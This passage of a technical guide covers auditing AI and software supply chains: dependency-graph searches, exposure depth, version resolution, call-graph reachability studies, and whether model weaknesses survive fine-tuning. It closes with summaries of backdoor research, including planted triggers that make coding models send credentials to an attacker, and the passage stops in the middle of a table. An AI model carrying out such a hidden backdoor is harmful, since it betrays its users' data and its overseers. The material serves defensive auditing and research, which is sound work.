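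Other groups have begun to catalogue AI flaws. Keller's *No CVE, no problem* points to the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), MITRE's ATLAS and work by OWASP. ATLAS and OWASP's lists describe kinds of attack, which an auditor can use to plan tests but can't match to a particular model. AVID collects reports about individual systems, but developers have no general duty to contribute. *Mind the Gap* (2024), a position paper, proposes an independent body to monitor reports of AI security incidents. It also predicts that AI agents will make existing shortcomings worse.

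Researchers who need such records today have to assemble them. Ma and colleagues took library flaws from OSV but found no standard public source for model flaws, so they searched user discussions for 13 kinds of risk and found 325 relevant issues among 109,211 models. The small number of reports doesn't show that the other models are safe, since most may never have been carefully tested.

An auditor who tests a model should record its exact revision, the prompts and settings, the number of runs and the number of failures. Even if a model passes 100 out of 100 independent runs, its true failure rate on such prompts could be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. The tests could also miss a backdoor if none of the prompts contained its trigger phrase.

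### Recording the result

The auditor should give each component one of three entries for each kind of flaw:

| Entry | Library code | Model file | Model behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known flawed | The installed version is in an advisory's affected range | A scanner or a person found dangerous code | A test reproduced the weakness |
| Checked and clear | The exact name and version match no advisory in a database that covers the registry | A scanner that supports the format finished and found nothing | A specified test found no failures |
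| Never checked | The version is unknown, or the code has no package name | The format is unsupported, or the scan failed or never finished | Nobody has run a relevant test |

Scanners raise many false alarms, so the auditor should mark each new alert as unconfirmed and change the entry if someone shows that the code is harmless. One component can also have different entries for different flaws. For example, a safetensors file may be free of dangerous code while nobody has tested the model for a backdoor.

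Only "checked and clear" is evidence of safety, and only for the flaws that the check covers. Each of these entries should record the date of the check and the version of the tool or database used, because a new advisory can change the result.

Suppose a system has 200 components. For one kind of flaw, 10 are known to be flawed, 130 have been checked and cleared, and 60 have never been checked. If the checks were accurate, between 10 and 70 components have a flaw of that kind. Counting the unchecked components as clear would make 190 look clean, when the auditor has evidence for only 130.

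## Computing which systems a flaw reaches and at what depth

Once the auditor has a list of links and a list of known flaws, a program can find the systems exposed to each flaw. The inventory lists what each system depends on, so the program follows the links in reverse, from the flawed component to everything that depends on it, and counts how many links away each system is.

### Searching outwards from a flaw

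The usual method is breadth-first search, which explores a network in order of distance. The program first reverses every dependency link, so that each component points to whatever depends on it. Then, for each flawed component, it does the following:

1. Give the flawed component distance 0 and put it in a queue.
2. Take the first item from the queue and look up its dependents.
3. Give each dependent that has no distance yet a distance one greater than the item's, and add it to the end of the queue.
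4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the queue is empty.

Every deployed system that has a distance is exposed to the flaw, and the distance is its depth. The first distance a system gets is always the shortest, because the program processes everything one link from the flaw before anything two links away. If the program also records which item led to each dependent, the auditor can show the system's developers one shortest path to the flaw. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) uses the same reversed search to find agent skills that depend on a flawed one.

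Suppose a company has four deployed systems, S1 to S4, with these dependencies:

| System or component | Depends on |
|---|---|
| S1 | agentkit, M2, files-tool |
| S2 | serve, M1 |
| S3 | loader, M0 |
| S4 | agentkit, files-tool |
| agentkit | serve |
| serve | loader |
| files-tool | http-lib |
| M2 | M1 |
| M1 | M0 |

M0 is a base model, M1 is fine-tuned from M0, and M2 is fine-tuned from M1. Files-tool is a tool server, and the rest are packages. Loader and http-lib contain vulnerable code, and M0 has a weakness in its behaviour.

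The search from loader finds serve and S3 at distance one. Serve leads to agentkit and S2 at distance two, and agentkit leads to S1 and S4 at distance three. Searches from all three flawed components give these depths:

| Flawed component | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| loader | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| http-lib | 2 | None | None | 2 |
| M0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | None |

The table contains nine exposures. This first count assumes that every link passes the flaw on, so later tests may reduce it.

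Each search visits each component and follows each link at most once, so it takes no more steps than the number of components plus the number of links. The example has 12 systems and components and 14 links, so a search takes at most 26 steps. The more detailed of the graphs that Hu and colleagues built has 123,992 versions of PyPI packages and 685,660 links, so a search takes at most about 810,000 steps per flaw. An ordinary computer could easily run even 180 such searches.

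A program can also search forwards from a system. The vulnerability-ranking tool described in *CAPE* (2026) does this once per flaw, and each search takes as much computation as a reversed one. A reversed search is better for a new advisory, because one search covers every system. When auditing a single system, a program can find the depth of everything in it with one forward search. The tool in *CAPE* also reports separately when a flawed package is missing from the graph, which may only mean that the inventory is incomplete.

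### Two measures of depth

The auditor can summarise the table in two ways:

share of exposures that are deep = exposures at depth two or more ÷ all exposures

share of systems exposed only deeply = exposed systems with no exposure at depth one ÷ all exposed systems

In the example, seven of the nine exposures (78%) are at depth two or more. Three of the four exposed systems (75%), S1, S2 and S4, have no exposure at depth one.

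The first measure is the share of exposures, pooled across all flaws, that a check of direct dependencies would miss. The shares for individual flaws are 75% for loader, 100% for http-lib and 67% for M0. The second measure is the share of exposed systems that a direct check would wrongly pass as clean.

The two measures are close here only by chance. If S1's developers also listed loader as a direct dependency, the first measure would fall to six of nine (67%) and the second to two of four (50%). S1 would still have two deep exposures, but a check of direct dependencies would no longer show it as clean.

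The 69% that Mir and colleagues found in Maven is the second measure, calculated for package versions instead of deployed systems. For npm, *Demystifying the Vulnerability Propagation and Its Evolution via Dependency Trees* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reported 2.7 million package versions with a flawed dependency at the end of 2020. One third of them had a flawed direct dependency and the rest had only flawed indirect ones, so the second measure was about 67%.

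If the auditor needs only the second measure, the depth of the nearest flaw, one search is enough. The program starts with all the flawed components in the queue at distance 0, and the first distance it records for each system is that depth. In the example, the depth is 1 for S3 and 2 for the others. This search doesn't count the exposures, because it records only one distance per system.

Auditing only a sample of systems can reveal most of the base components without showing which links matter most. In *Tracing dependency networks explains how origins shape downstream vulnerability*, Niu, Azhar and colleagues (2026) tested this on 1,620 artificial networks, each with 100 base components. Tracing back from 7% of the end points was enough, on average, to find 90 of the 100. They had to trace 88% to rank the links reliably by how many pairs of base component and end point each link connects.

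### Resolving versions first

Most packages accept a range of versions for each dependency, so before searching, the auditor has to resolve each range to the version the system installed.

*PyPitfall* (Mahon, Hou and Yao, 2025) compared the requirements of 378,573 PyPI packages with 67 known flaws. It found 4,655 packages whose requirements allow only flawed versions of at least one dependency, so every successful installation includes a flaw. Another 141,044 packages allow both flawed and unaffected versions. A search that treated every permitted version as installed would count both groups as exposed, although many installations of packages in the second group may be free of these flaws.

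Version requirements also restrict each other. In an example from Mahon and colleagues, package P depends on A and B. A requires version 1.5 or later of package D, and B requires 1.7 or later. The installer has to satisfy both, so it installs version 1.7 or later. If version 1.7 fixed a flaw in D, a search that considered only the path through A would report an exposure that can't occur.

Assuming that npm always installs the newest permitted version can identify the wrong dependencies. Liu and colleagues describe a package, C, that accepts any version of D from 1.1.0 up to but not including 2.0.0. The newest match is 1.2.0, which requires package E. But npm has already installed D 1.1.0 to meet another requirement, so it reuses that copy and installs neither D 1.2.0 nor E.

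The researchers compared two ways of predicting dependency trees with real npm installations. A tool that resolved each requirement separately got the whole tree right for 53% of package versions, while a program that imitated npm's rules did so for 91%. Both found about 98% of the flawed components, but the simpler tool found only 78% of the paths to them, while the other found 93%. The simpler tool may therefore be good enough to show that a flaw is present, but it is less reliable for depth, which depends on the paths. The component and path percentages reflect what the tools missed, but not any false exposures they added.

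Resolving versions can be much harder than searching the graph. Bhardwaj notes that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. In practice it is often quick, and Bhardwaj's program took a median of 27 milliseconds on graphs of 1,000 skills. For a deployed system, the installer has already chosen the versions, and the auditor can read them from the lock file or the running container.

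The same package version can have different dependencies in different systems. Suppose systems S1 and S2 both contain serve 2.0, but S1 has the flawed loader 1.4 and S2 has the corrected loader 1.5. If the auditor merges their graphs, serve 2.0 gains links to both versions of loader, and a search from loader 1.4 wrongly reaches S2. Keeping a separate copy of each system's package links prevents this but makes the graph larger.

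Google's deps.dev service works out the full dependencies of each package version separately, then inverts the results to list each package's dependents. Wetter explains in *Enumerating dependents using BigQuery* that the service records the minimum depth between each package and dependent. It resolves only one dependency graph for each package version, roughly what a fresh installation on Linux would produce, and it leaves out closed-source software. A company should therefore use its own installation records for its deployed systems.

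### Loops and repeated paths

Dependencies can form loops, such as when A needs B and B needs A. A program that follows every link without recording which packages it has visited could loop forever. Mahon and colleagues found a PyPI package, square-0-5, that depends on itself through a chain of 75 links and sends the installer pip into an infinite loop. Its author had encoded the rules of Sudoku as package requirements. Loops also occur in ordinary software, and Hu and colleagues counted 619 in their graph of packages related to language models.

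Breadth-first search stops even when dependencies form a loop, because it gives each component a distance only once and doesn't add it to the queue again. The search still finds the shortest path, since going round a loop only adds links.

The same rule prevents double counting when several paths lead to one flaw. Hu and colleagues found 35,667 diamonds, in which a package reaches the same dependency through two others. The number of paths can grow very quickly when diamonds connect. Liu and colleagues found that affected npm package versions had an average of 33 paths to flawed components. They left out the 0.5% of package versions with more than 1,000 paths because listing them all took too long. A breadth-first search finds the depths without listing every path.

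Niu and colleagues give an extreme example from Bioconductor, a collection of software packages for biology. The package rtracklayer depends on GenomicAlignments, and this one link connects four base packages to 342 packages at the other end of the network. That makes 1,368 pairs, but 221,031 paths run through the link. If each base package had one flaw and the 342 packages were deployed systems, the auditor should report 1,368 exposures in 342 systems.

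### Links that may not pass a flaw on

Once an auditor knows which package versions each system uses, they can determine with certainty which systems a flawed package reaches. A weakness in a model is harder to trace because fine-tuning may remove it. If the auditor hasn't yet tested whether the weakness remains, they can assign each dependency link a probability that the flaw passes along it.

The probabilities here concern a flaw that someone has already found. *Forecasting the risk of software choices* (2024) instead estimates the chance that each library in a dependency tree will receive a new CVE, then combines the estimates. In its example, a library had about a 16% chance of facing a new vulnerability within 45 days.

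Along a single path, the auditor can multiply the probabilities. Suppose M1 has a 0.5 chance of inheriting M0's weakness and, if it does, M2 has a 0.8 chance of inheriting it from M1. The chance that M2 has the weakness is then:

0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4

The 0.8 has to be the chance that the weakness passes to M2 after it has passed to M1. A rate measured on other weaknesses may mislead. Suppose half of all weaknesses survive any amount of fine-tuning and the other half survive none. One round of fine-tuning keeps 50% of them, so multiplying 50% by 50% gives an estimate of 25% after two rounds. The true figure is 50%, because every weakness that survives the first round also survives the second.

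With the probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the expected number of exposures in the four systems falls from nine to 7.9. The flawed packages still account for six. M0 adds 1 for S3, which uses it directly, 0.5 for S2 and 0.4 for S1. These expected values can be added even though S1 can inherit the weakness only if M1 has it.

When there are several paths, the calculation depends on whether they share links. If two paths share none, and all their links are independent, the chance that the flaw arrives by at least one of them is:

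1 − (1 − chance by first path) × (1 − chance by second path)

Now add a fifth system, S5, which uses two models, A and B. Both are fine-tuned versions of M1, and each has a 0.8 chance of inheriting the weakness if M1 has it. There are two paths to M0:

S5 → A → M1 → M0

S5 → B → M1 → M0

The weakness has a 0.4 chance of passing along each path. Treating the paths as independent gives 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64. That can't be right, because M1 has only a 0.5 chance of having the weakness, and A and B can't inherit it from M1 otherwise. The auditor should count the shared link once:

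0.5 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.48

Treating paths as independent gives the wrong answer, but that answer is still useful as an upper limit because it is never too low, provided the links themselves are independent. This follows from Harris's inequality, which *Approximating two-terminal network reliability* (Feng, Fu and Guo, 2026) uses in its analysis. The probability of the most likely single path gives a lower limit. For S5, the upper limit is 0.64 and the lower limit is 0.4. If both limits lead to the same decision, the auditor can stop there.

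An extra path can only raise the chance that a flaw reaches a system, but a spare supplier can keep the system running during an outage. Niu and colleagues found that cutting a link caused smaller losses when inputs were replaceable. An assistant that can switch between two models may keep working if either is withdrawn, but it can inherit weaknesses from both.

### Why exact answers are hard

An auditor can always compute the exact probability that a flaw reaches a system by listing every combination of links that do and don't pass the flaw, then adding up the probabilities of the combinations in which the flaw reaches the system. S5 has three uncertain links, which give eight combinations. Each extra uncertain link doubles the number, so thirty would give more than a billion.

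Computing how likely a flaw is to reach a given system is a network reliability problem, which asks how likely one point in a network is to reach another when each link works with a given probability. Feng and colleagues explain that calculating this probability exactly is #P-complete, even in networks without loops. #P-complete problems are the hardest in #P, a class of counting problems, and researchers think it unlikely that any method can solve them all efficiently. A decision diagram can save work by compactly storing the combinations of working and failed links, but its size generally grows exponentially with the number of links, according to *Efficient Network Reliability Computation in Uncertain Graphs* (2020).

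Many audits avoid this difficulty. If every model in a lineage has one parent, there is only one path to each ancestor, and multiplying the link probabilities along it gives an exact answer. Links that always pass on the flaw don't add combinations to check. The problem becomes hard when many uncertain paths split and rejoin, as they can when people merge models or build systems from several related ones.

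### Estimating reach by simulation

*Principled Network Reliability Approximation* (2018) notes that researchers and practitioners rely on simulation for large networks. The program runs the breadth-first search many times. At each uncertain link, it uses a random number to decide whether the flaw passes. The estimated probability that the flaw reaches a system is the share of runs in which it does.

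*An In-Depth Comparison of s-t Reliability Algorithms over Uncertain Graphs* (Ke, Khan and Lim, 2019) describes this method for a single target. They save time by making the random choice for a link only when the search reaches it, and by stopping the search at the target. An auditor can instead let each search finish, so the same runs give estimates for every system. In some runs the flaw may arrive by a path longer than the shortest one, so the program should record the depth in each run.

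If the true probability is R and the program makes K runs, the standard error of the estimate is:

√(R × (1 − R) ÷ K)

For S5, 10,000 runs give a standard error of 0.005, so the estimate will usually be within one percentage point of 48%. They take at most 10,000 times as much work as an ordinary search. Ke and colleagues report that a few thousand runs can give reasonable accuracy.

Simulation can also handle links that aren't independent. Suppose the makers of A and B both used the same safety dataset, which either removes this weakness or doesn't. The program can make one random choice for the dataset in each run and apply it to both models. Making a separate choice for each model would overestimate the chance that at least one keeps the weakness.

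Estimating the probability of a rare event takes many more runs. By a formula from Ke and colleagues, about 2,300 runs are enough to estimate a probability of 0.48 to within 10% of its value with 95% confidence, and 1.1 million are enough for a probability of 0.001. In *Estimation of Small s-t Reliabilities in Acyclic Networks* (2007), Laumanns and Zenklusen tested a specialised method on loop-free networks with up to a million points. It did better than direct simulation when the probabilities were small.

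Feng and colleagues have since found an efficient approximation for all directed networks, including those with loops. It reuses work from likely destinations to estimate less likely ones, so its running time doesn't grow as the probability shrinks. They prove an upper limit on that time, which grows with the number of components times the number of links. For Hu and colleagues' PyPI graph, that product is about 85 billion, before accounting for the required accuracy, so an auditor would first want to remove everything that doesn't lie between the flaw and the system.

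Estimating a tiny chance that a flaw does not reach a system is probably even harder. An estimate of 99.9% for exposure may be accurate to within 1%, but an error of that size would be about ten times the remaining 0.1%. Feng and colleagues cite evidence that no efficient method can estimate that remainder to a chosen relative accuracy in every network, even if the network has no loops. This matters little for most audits, because a system with a 99.9% chance of exposure needs attention anyway.

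The link probabilities are usually a bigger source of error than the simulation. If the auditor knows only that M1's chance of inheriting the weakness is between 0.3 and 0.7, S5's chance of exposure is between 29% and 67%. In a larger network with independent links, the auditor can find the range by running the simulation once with every link at its lowest plausible probability and once with every link at its highest. Testing M1 for the weakness could narrow that range, but more simulation runs won't.

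## Testing whether vulnerable code can be called

A search of the dependency graph finds systems that contain a flawed package, but many of them never run the flawed code. An auditor can narrow the list by checking whether each system could call the vulnerable function, and then whether an attacker could exploit that call.

CVE-2021-23337, for example, is a flaw in the `template` function of lodash, a JavaScript library of general-purpose functions. The flaw is:

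- present in a system that has an affected release of lodash installed
- callable if a chain of function calls leads from the system's code to `template`
- exploitable if an attacker can also control what the system passes to `template` well enough to do harm.

A flaw is "present" if the system depends, directly or indirectly, on the package that contains it, and "callable" if the system's code can reach the vulnerable function. For example, if a system uses lodash only to loop over lists and the flaw is in an unrelated function, the flaw is present but not callable.

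### From the patch to a call path

The analysis has four steps:

1. Find the vulnerable functions. Advisories rarely name them, so the auditor compares the code before and after the fix and lists the functions that the patch changed.
2. Build a call graph, which is a map of which functions call which. Most tools use static analysis, meaning that they read the code without running it. The graph has to cover the system's own code and every package between it and the flaw.
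3. Search the graph for a path to a vulnerable function from an entry point, such as the function that starts the program or the one that handles a request.
4. Follow the path to see whether an attacker can supply the input that triggers the flaw, or whether some function on the way checks or replaces that input.

A mistake in an early step affects everything after it. If the patch also tidied up unrelated functions, harmless code goes on the list of vulnerable functions. If the auditor leaves out an entry point, the search misses any path that starts only there.

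The last step usually needs a person. Apache Logging Services' *How I learned to Stop Worrying and Love the VEX* (2025) gives an example from Log4j, whose core module uses a parsing library called Jackson only to read configuration files that the operator already trusts. Typical parser flaws in Jackson are therefore callable from Log4j but not exploitable. The post also examines several flaws in SnakeYAML, a parser that Jackson depends on, and finds none that an attacker could exploit through Jackson. This work was very slow because it meant checking every path for code that would block a harmful input.

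### What the largest npm study found

*From Noise to Signal* (Pu, Ying and Gu), a paper for the February 2026 NDSS security conference, traced 27 known flaws through npm using a dataset of 34.7 million package versions.

Building call graphs on that scale takes a lot of computing. An existing tool, Jelly, analyses a program and all its dependencies together, and with 4 GB of memory it finished only 37 of 99 test packages. The researchers' tool, VulTracer, analyses each package version separately and stores the resulting graph, which it can reuse indefinitely because the contents of a published npm version never change. To trace a flaw, VulTracer joins the stored graphs by matching the functions one package calls with those another makes available.

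Pu and colleagues first examined package versions that depend directly on a flawed release. Four of the flaws show how much the results vary:

| Flaw | Package | Direct dependents | Import the package | Call any of its functions | Call a flawed function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2021-23337 | lodash | 396,112 | 66.7% | 61.6% | 2.9% |
| CVE-2022-3517 | minimatch | 38,112 | 75.2% | 41.4% | 41.4% |
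| CVE-2022-25883 | semver | 139,257 | 79.8% | 73.4% | 52.6% |
| CVE-2017-16137 | debug | 70,297 | 77.0% | 73.2% | 71.8% |

Lodash has hundreds of functions, and `template` is only the 49th most used, so few dependents call it. The debug package's flaw is in the function that does its one main job. Averaged over all 27 flaws, 58% of direct dependents import something from the flawed package and 32% call a flawed function.

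The researchers then traced the flaws through longer dependency chains. On average, 68.28% of the packages that a package-level check would flag had no path to the flawed code, and the paper describes these alerts as apparent false positives.

The 68.28% figure is an unweighted average of 27 percentages, so a flaw that affects two packages counts as much as one that affects 50,000. Pooling the packages across all the flaws gives about 73%. The totals also seem to include the flawed package itself. For a flaw in @fastly/js-compute, the study lists two affected packages, one of which can reach the flawed code. That one must be js-compute, since none of its direct dependents calls the flawed functions. Excluding the flawed packages would probably raise the average.

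To test VulTracer, Pu and colleagues ran the test suites of seven projects and recorded which functions called which. VulTracer found an average of 84% of the calls within each project and reported no false ones, but it found only 65% of the calls between packages (274 of 421). Because it misses calls, some packages that it judged unable to call flawed code may be able to, and the researchers describe their function-level results as a lower bound.

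Missed calls matter more on long paths. If a path crosses three package boundaries, with one call at each, and the tool has a 65% chance of finding each call, it would find the whole path only 27% of the time. Real packages often call the same function in several places, which improves the odds. Even so, missed calls may partly explain why callable flaws appeared to spread only a short way. About 97% of the packages that could call a flaw were within four links of it, and none was more than eight links away, while package-level reach extended to 32 links.

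A second test compared VulTracer with npm audit, npm's own checker, on 12 applications. The researchers reviewed npm audit's 53 alerts by hand and judged 21 to be correct. VulTracer kept all 21 and removed 30 of the 32 false ones. The result is encouraging, but 21 correct alerts are too few to estimate how often VulTracer would dismiss a real problem.

The share of packages that can call flawed code is much higher in the npm study than in Maven, where Mir and colleagues found it to be just over 1%. The choice of flaws may explain part of the gap, because that study included several in the main functions of very popular packages.

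### The chance of crossing a package boundary

DevGuard's *What Is a Transitive Dependency*, part of the documentation for a security tool, offers a simple rule for how exposure falls with depth. It cites an npm call-graph study, without naming it, for a 26.3% chance that a flaw crosses one package boundary. For two boundaries, it multiplies:

0.263 × 0.263 ≈ 0.069, or 6.9%

DevGuard also gives the study's package counts: 2,360 directly affected, 1,487 after one step and 512 after two. The second count is 63% of the first, and the third is 34% of the second. The counts fall more slowly than they would if each were 26.3% of the one before, which would leave about 621 packages after one step and 163 after two.

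Both sets of figures could be right, because 26.3% is the chance that one dependent is affected, while the counts also depend on how many dependents there are. If the 2,360 packages had an average of 2.4 dependents each, about 5,650 packages would be one step away, and 26.3% of those is about 1,487. The next step would need an average of 1.3 dependents. DevGuard doesn't give the number of dependents, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

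The unnamed study doesn't appear to be the one by Pu and colleagues, because the counts don't match. It also doesn't appear to be *SōjiTantei* (Chinthanet, Gaikovina Kula and colleagues, 2021), which analysed only 780 client projects, too few to produce 2,360 affected packages.

The 26.3% is plausible as an average. Across all 27 flaws that Pu and colleagues traced, about 27% of direct dependents call a flawed function. But an auditor shouldn't apply the 26.3% to a particular flaw, because it would be nine times too high for the flaw in lodash and little more than a third of the true share for the one in debug. Squaring it also assumes that a flaw that has crossed one boundary has the same chance of crossing the next.

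### The dispute over deep dependencies

Semgrep's *Overrated and underperforming* (2024) argues that function-level analysis works well for direct dependencies but poorly for deeper ones. Semgrep had a commercial interest in this argument because it sells a dependency scanner and did not then offer the deep analysis that some competitors did.

One of the post's two main objections is that deep analysis raises too many false alarms. Static analysis treats any branch of a program as one that might run, and many call graphs leave out the values that functions receive, so a graph can contain paths that the program could never follow. Semgrep considers these errors manageable within one project but not across many layers of dependencies.

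The other objection is that developers can do little about the flaws the analysis finds. They can ask the maintainers of the intermediate package to update it, force a newer version of the flawed package and risk breaking something, or replace the intermediate package.

Semgrep supports its own approach with a 2022 study in which it found only 31 of 1,614 alerts (about 2%) to be reachable. But Semgrep analyzed only the projects' own code, so a flaw that the projects could call only through another package would have counted as unreachable.

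Only two of the 23 alerts that VulTracer kept in the test on 12 applications were false. Another way to avoid false alarms is to run the code. *FIKA* (2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to write small programs that try to make a project call its libraries. Across eight projects, it reached 609 of 1,465 calls to library code that had not previously run in tests. A successful run proves that the project can make the call, which rules out a false alarm about reachability. Whether the projects can make the other 856 calls remains unknown.

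There is also evidence that developers can act on deep findings. Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications*, reported flaws to the maintainers of 72 packages that could call vulnerable code inside a dependency. Maintainers of 28 have fixed this by requiring a newer version of that dependency. This fix works only if a corrected version exists, so Semgrep's objection still applies when the maintainers of intermediate packages have not released one.

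Semgrep no longer rejects the idea, and its later documentation describes a feature that downloads the dependencies on the path to a flawed package and scans their code with the same rules it applies to the customer's code.

Missed calls may be a more serious problem with deep analysis than false alarms, which waste developers' time, because a missed call can leave a real flaw in place. Chinthanet and colleagues report 83.3% accuracy for their npm tool, but *When Static Reachability Says No* (Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski, 2026) reports that the tool missed 47.6% of the reachable cases that a manual check found.

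### Why Python AI code is hard to trace

Python programs often decide what to call while they are running, which makes their call graphs harder to build. For example, a program can import a module whose name it read from a settings file, and a tool that analyzes only the source code can't determine which module that will be.

Plugin registries cause a similar problem. A registry stores functions or classes under names, and the program later looks one up and calls it. Keras, for example, builds a model from the layer names in the model's `config.json` file. The source code contains the lookup, but the names are in the model file, so a complete list of the functions and classes that one model can call may not hold for another.

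A call graph of a package's Python code stops where compiled code begins, which leaves another gap because many machine-learning packages do their heavy computation in C or C++. Packages may also bundle compiled libraries from other projects. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that only 1,878 of the 100,000 most popular Python packages do this, but that the bundled libraries affect 28% of packages through dependencies.

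The auditor first has to identify the exact copy of a bundled library, because a Linux distribution's repaired copy can have the same main version number as a flawed one. Alexopoulos and colleagues hash the library's code and compare the result with past distribution packages. If nothing matches, they usually call a function in the library that returns its version. On a test set of 217 libraries, their method reported no false CVE matches, while at least two thirds of the matches from each of four existing tools were false.

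The researchers then joined call graphs of the Python code to call graphs of the compiled code. They examined ten flaws in compiled libraries and looked for packages that required a version of a popular package containing one of these flaws. They found 3,831 such packages, of which 312 (8%) could call the flawed function.

That low share comes mostly from Pillow, the image library, which accounts for 3,424 of the 3,831 packages. Only 104 of those (3%) could call the flawed font-handling function, while 208 of the other 407 (51%) could call the flawed code. An auditor who assumed that 92% of such alerts were harmless, which is about right for Pillow, would therefore misjudge many of the other packages.

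Call graphs of installed packages also leave out the Python files that a model's repository can supply through the `trust_remote_code` setting. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) collected 128,487 Python files from model repositories and used the call-graph tool JARVIS to identify 67,009 (52%) that loading a model could run. The auditor should add such files to the graph, along with any packages they import.

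No call graph of this kind includes run-time links between tools.

### Tests of Python tools

Python call-graph tools do well on small test programs. *CPyGraph* (2026) presents a tool that analyses Python's compiled bytecode. It reports that the tool found every expected call in the project's own tests and that 98.9% of the calls the tool reported were correct. The tool also analysed 2,462 of 2,500 real packages without failing, but this doesn't show that the resulting call graphs are complete.

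Results on real programs are much weaker. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski cite several tests of PyCG, the tool that Alexopoulos and colleagues used for Python code. PyCG found about 70% of the calls in graphs that its developers had drawn up by hand. A later test recorded the calls made while 39 projects ran, and PyCG's graphs contained only 49% of them, mostly because PyCG doesn't model calls on Python's built-in types. The two researchers also cite a 2025 study in which another tool, PoTo, found calls that PyCG had missed. The study concluded that missing calls were a more pressing problem than false ones.

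Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski ran their own test, using the code-analysis tool Joern on asciinema, which records terminal sessions, and Sublist3r, which searches for a website's subdomains. They listed every function that Joern's graph could not reach from each program's entry points, then ran the program to see whether any of those functions executed.

| Program | Functions | Unreachable in Joern's graph | Of those, executed |
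|---|---|---|---|
| asciinema | 134 | 123 | 113 |
| Sublist3r | 98 | 24 | 19 |

The researchers wrote some of the asciinema test runs after seeing Joern's results, but the project's own test script alone executed 86 of the 123 functions. The newest release of Joern produced the same results.

These error rates don't apply to Python programs in general, because the researchers chose two small programs for which Joern's graph disagreed with an existing handmade graph. They tested only the programs' own code, not their dependencies. But any path to a flaw in a dependency starts in the program's own code, so if the graph omits a call there, it can also miss all the code reached through that call.

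A few missing calls caused much of the error. The asciinema program stores the class for each command, such as "record" or "play", in a variable and calls it later, but Joern didn't connect the variable to the class. Adding four missing calls to the graph made 50 of the 113 functions reachable. Joern also missed calls that Python makes implicitly, such as those at the start and end of a `with` block.

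A scanner had raised six security warnings about the two programs. Joern's graph marked five of the functions involved as unreachable, but all five ran, including one that starts other programs on the user's computer.

Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski tried a rule that changes "not reachable" to "unknown" when the call graph shows signs of a gap near the function, such as very few links in its file. The rule corrected 62 of the 113 wrong answers for asciinema and 15 of the 19 for Sublist3r, but none of the five that involved security warnings. In those cases, the missing call was often several steps earlier, too far from the function for the rule to detect.

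Hand-made call graphs are also an unreliable standard for judging tools. In asciinema, 66 functions were unreachable in both Joern's graph and the manual one, but 57 of them ran. A tool can therefore score well against a manual graph because both miss the same calls.

### When a missing path can close a finding

Companies can use a VEX document, a machine-readable statement about known flaws, to record that a flaw doesn't affect a product. DevGuard's *Vulnerability Mitigation Strategies* lists the accepted reasons for saying so, including that the vulnerable code is never in the execution path. Because Python call graphs contain errors, a search of one that finds no path to the vulnerable code isn't enough to support that claim.

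An auditor has reasonable grounds to close a finding if all of these conditions hold:

- The vulnerable functions are known, and they do harm only when something calls them. This rules out malicious releases that run as soon as Python starts.
- The graph covers every package on every path to the flaw, including compiled code and any code that comes with a model.
- Someone has checked the dynamic imports, registries and other calls that the tool could not resolve.
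- The vulnerable functions did not execute when the team ran the system's tests and typical tasks.

The last condition can show that the graph is wrong, as it did for asciinema, but it can't prove that a function is unreachable, because another input might still trigger it. If any condition fails, the auditor should record "no path found" and leave the finding open, perhaps with a lower priority. The auditor should also recheck a closed finding whenever the code, its settings or the model changes, since any of these changes can add a path.

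Some tools check only whether a program appears to import a package. GitLab's *Static reachability analysis* describes such a feature for Python and Java. It relies on a list matching package names to the names programs use to import them. This kind of check can't show whether the program calls a particular function in a package it imports.

If nothing seems to import the flawed package, the team can try removing it. This may often be possible, since an average of 42% of direct dependents in the npm study never imported the flawed package they had declared. If the system works without the package, the flaw is gone and the team doesn't have to rely on the call graph. If the analysis missed an import, the program will usually fail with an error when it reaches that line, which is easier to notice than a wrongly dismissed flaw.

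## Testing whether a weakness survives changes to a model

Call graphs can't show whether a derivative has inherited a weakness from its parent model, because weights contain no function calls to follow. The auditor has to test how the derivative behaves. The chance of finding the weakness depends partly on how much of the parent's weights the derivative keeps:

| Change | What remains of the parent's weights |
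|---|---|
| Quantisation | All of them, rounded |
| Adapter | All of them, with a small correction on top |
| Full fine-tuning | All of them, usually with slight changes |
| Merging | A share, blended with other models' weights |
| Distillation | None |

A weakness generally survives better when more of the original model remains, but there are exceptions. Some backdoors disappear after a short round of fine-tuning, and others pass to a distilled model that has none of the teacher's weights.

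Most of the experiments use backdoors, because researchers who plant one know which trigger to test. They report the attack success rate, the share of inputs with the trigger that make the model do what the attacker wanted.

### Full fine-tuning

Fine-tuning examples almost never contain a backdoor's trigger, so the model isn't trained to ignore it. The backdoor fades only if fine-tuning happens to change the weights it relies on.

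Kurita and colleagues (2020) described attacks that poison a pretrained model's weights. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) tested backdoors that made a model write insecure code. Those backdoors stayed active through safety training that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers, as Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*.

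Zhan and colleagues ran a newer test on three Qwen models that write code. They planted a backdoor that made each model send a file of credentials to an attacker when a certain comment appeared in its input. The backdoor worked every time at first. They then fine-tuned the models on harmless software tasks for 3,000 training steps, and the success rate fell to 8% in the 3-billion-parameter model, 20% in the 7-billion-parameter model and 7% in the 30-billion-parameter model. Further training on the same data did not remove the backdoor from the 7-billion-parameter model.

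Even a low success rate can be dangerous if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 7% chance of success, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 52% chance of succeeding at least once.

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways of planting a backdoor that makes a model refuse to answer. The attacker used the task of judging whether film reviews are positive. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on clean examples of the same task. The table shows the success rate before and after this fine-tuning.

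| Type of backdoor | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama 3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple trigger (BadNet) | 100% → 70% | 46% → 0% | 87% → 4% |
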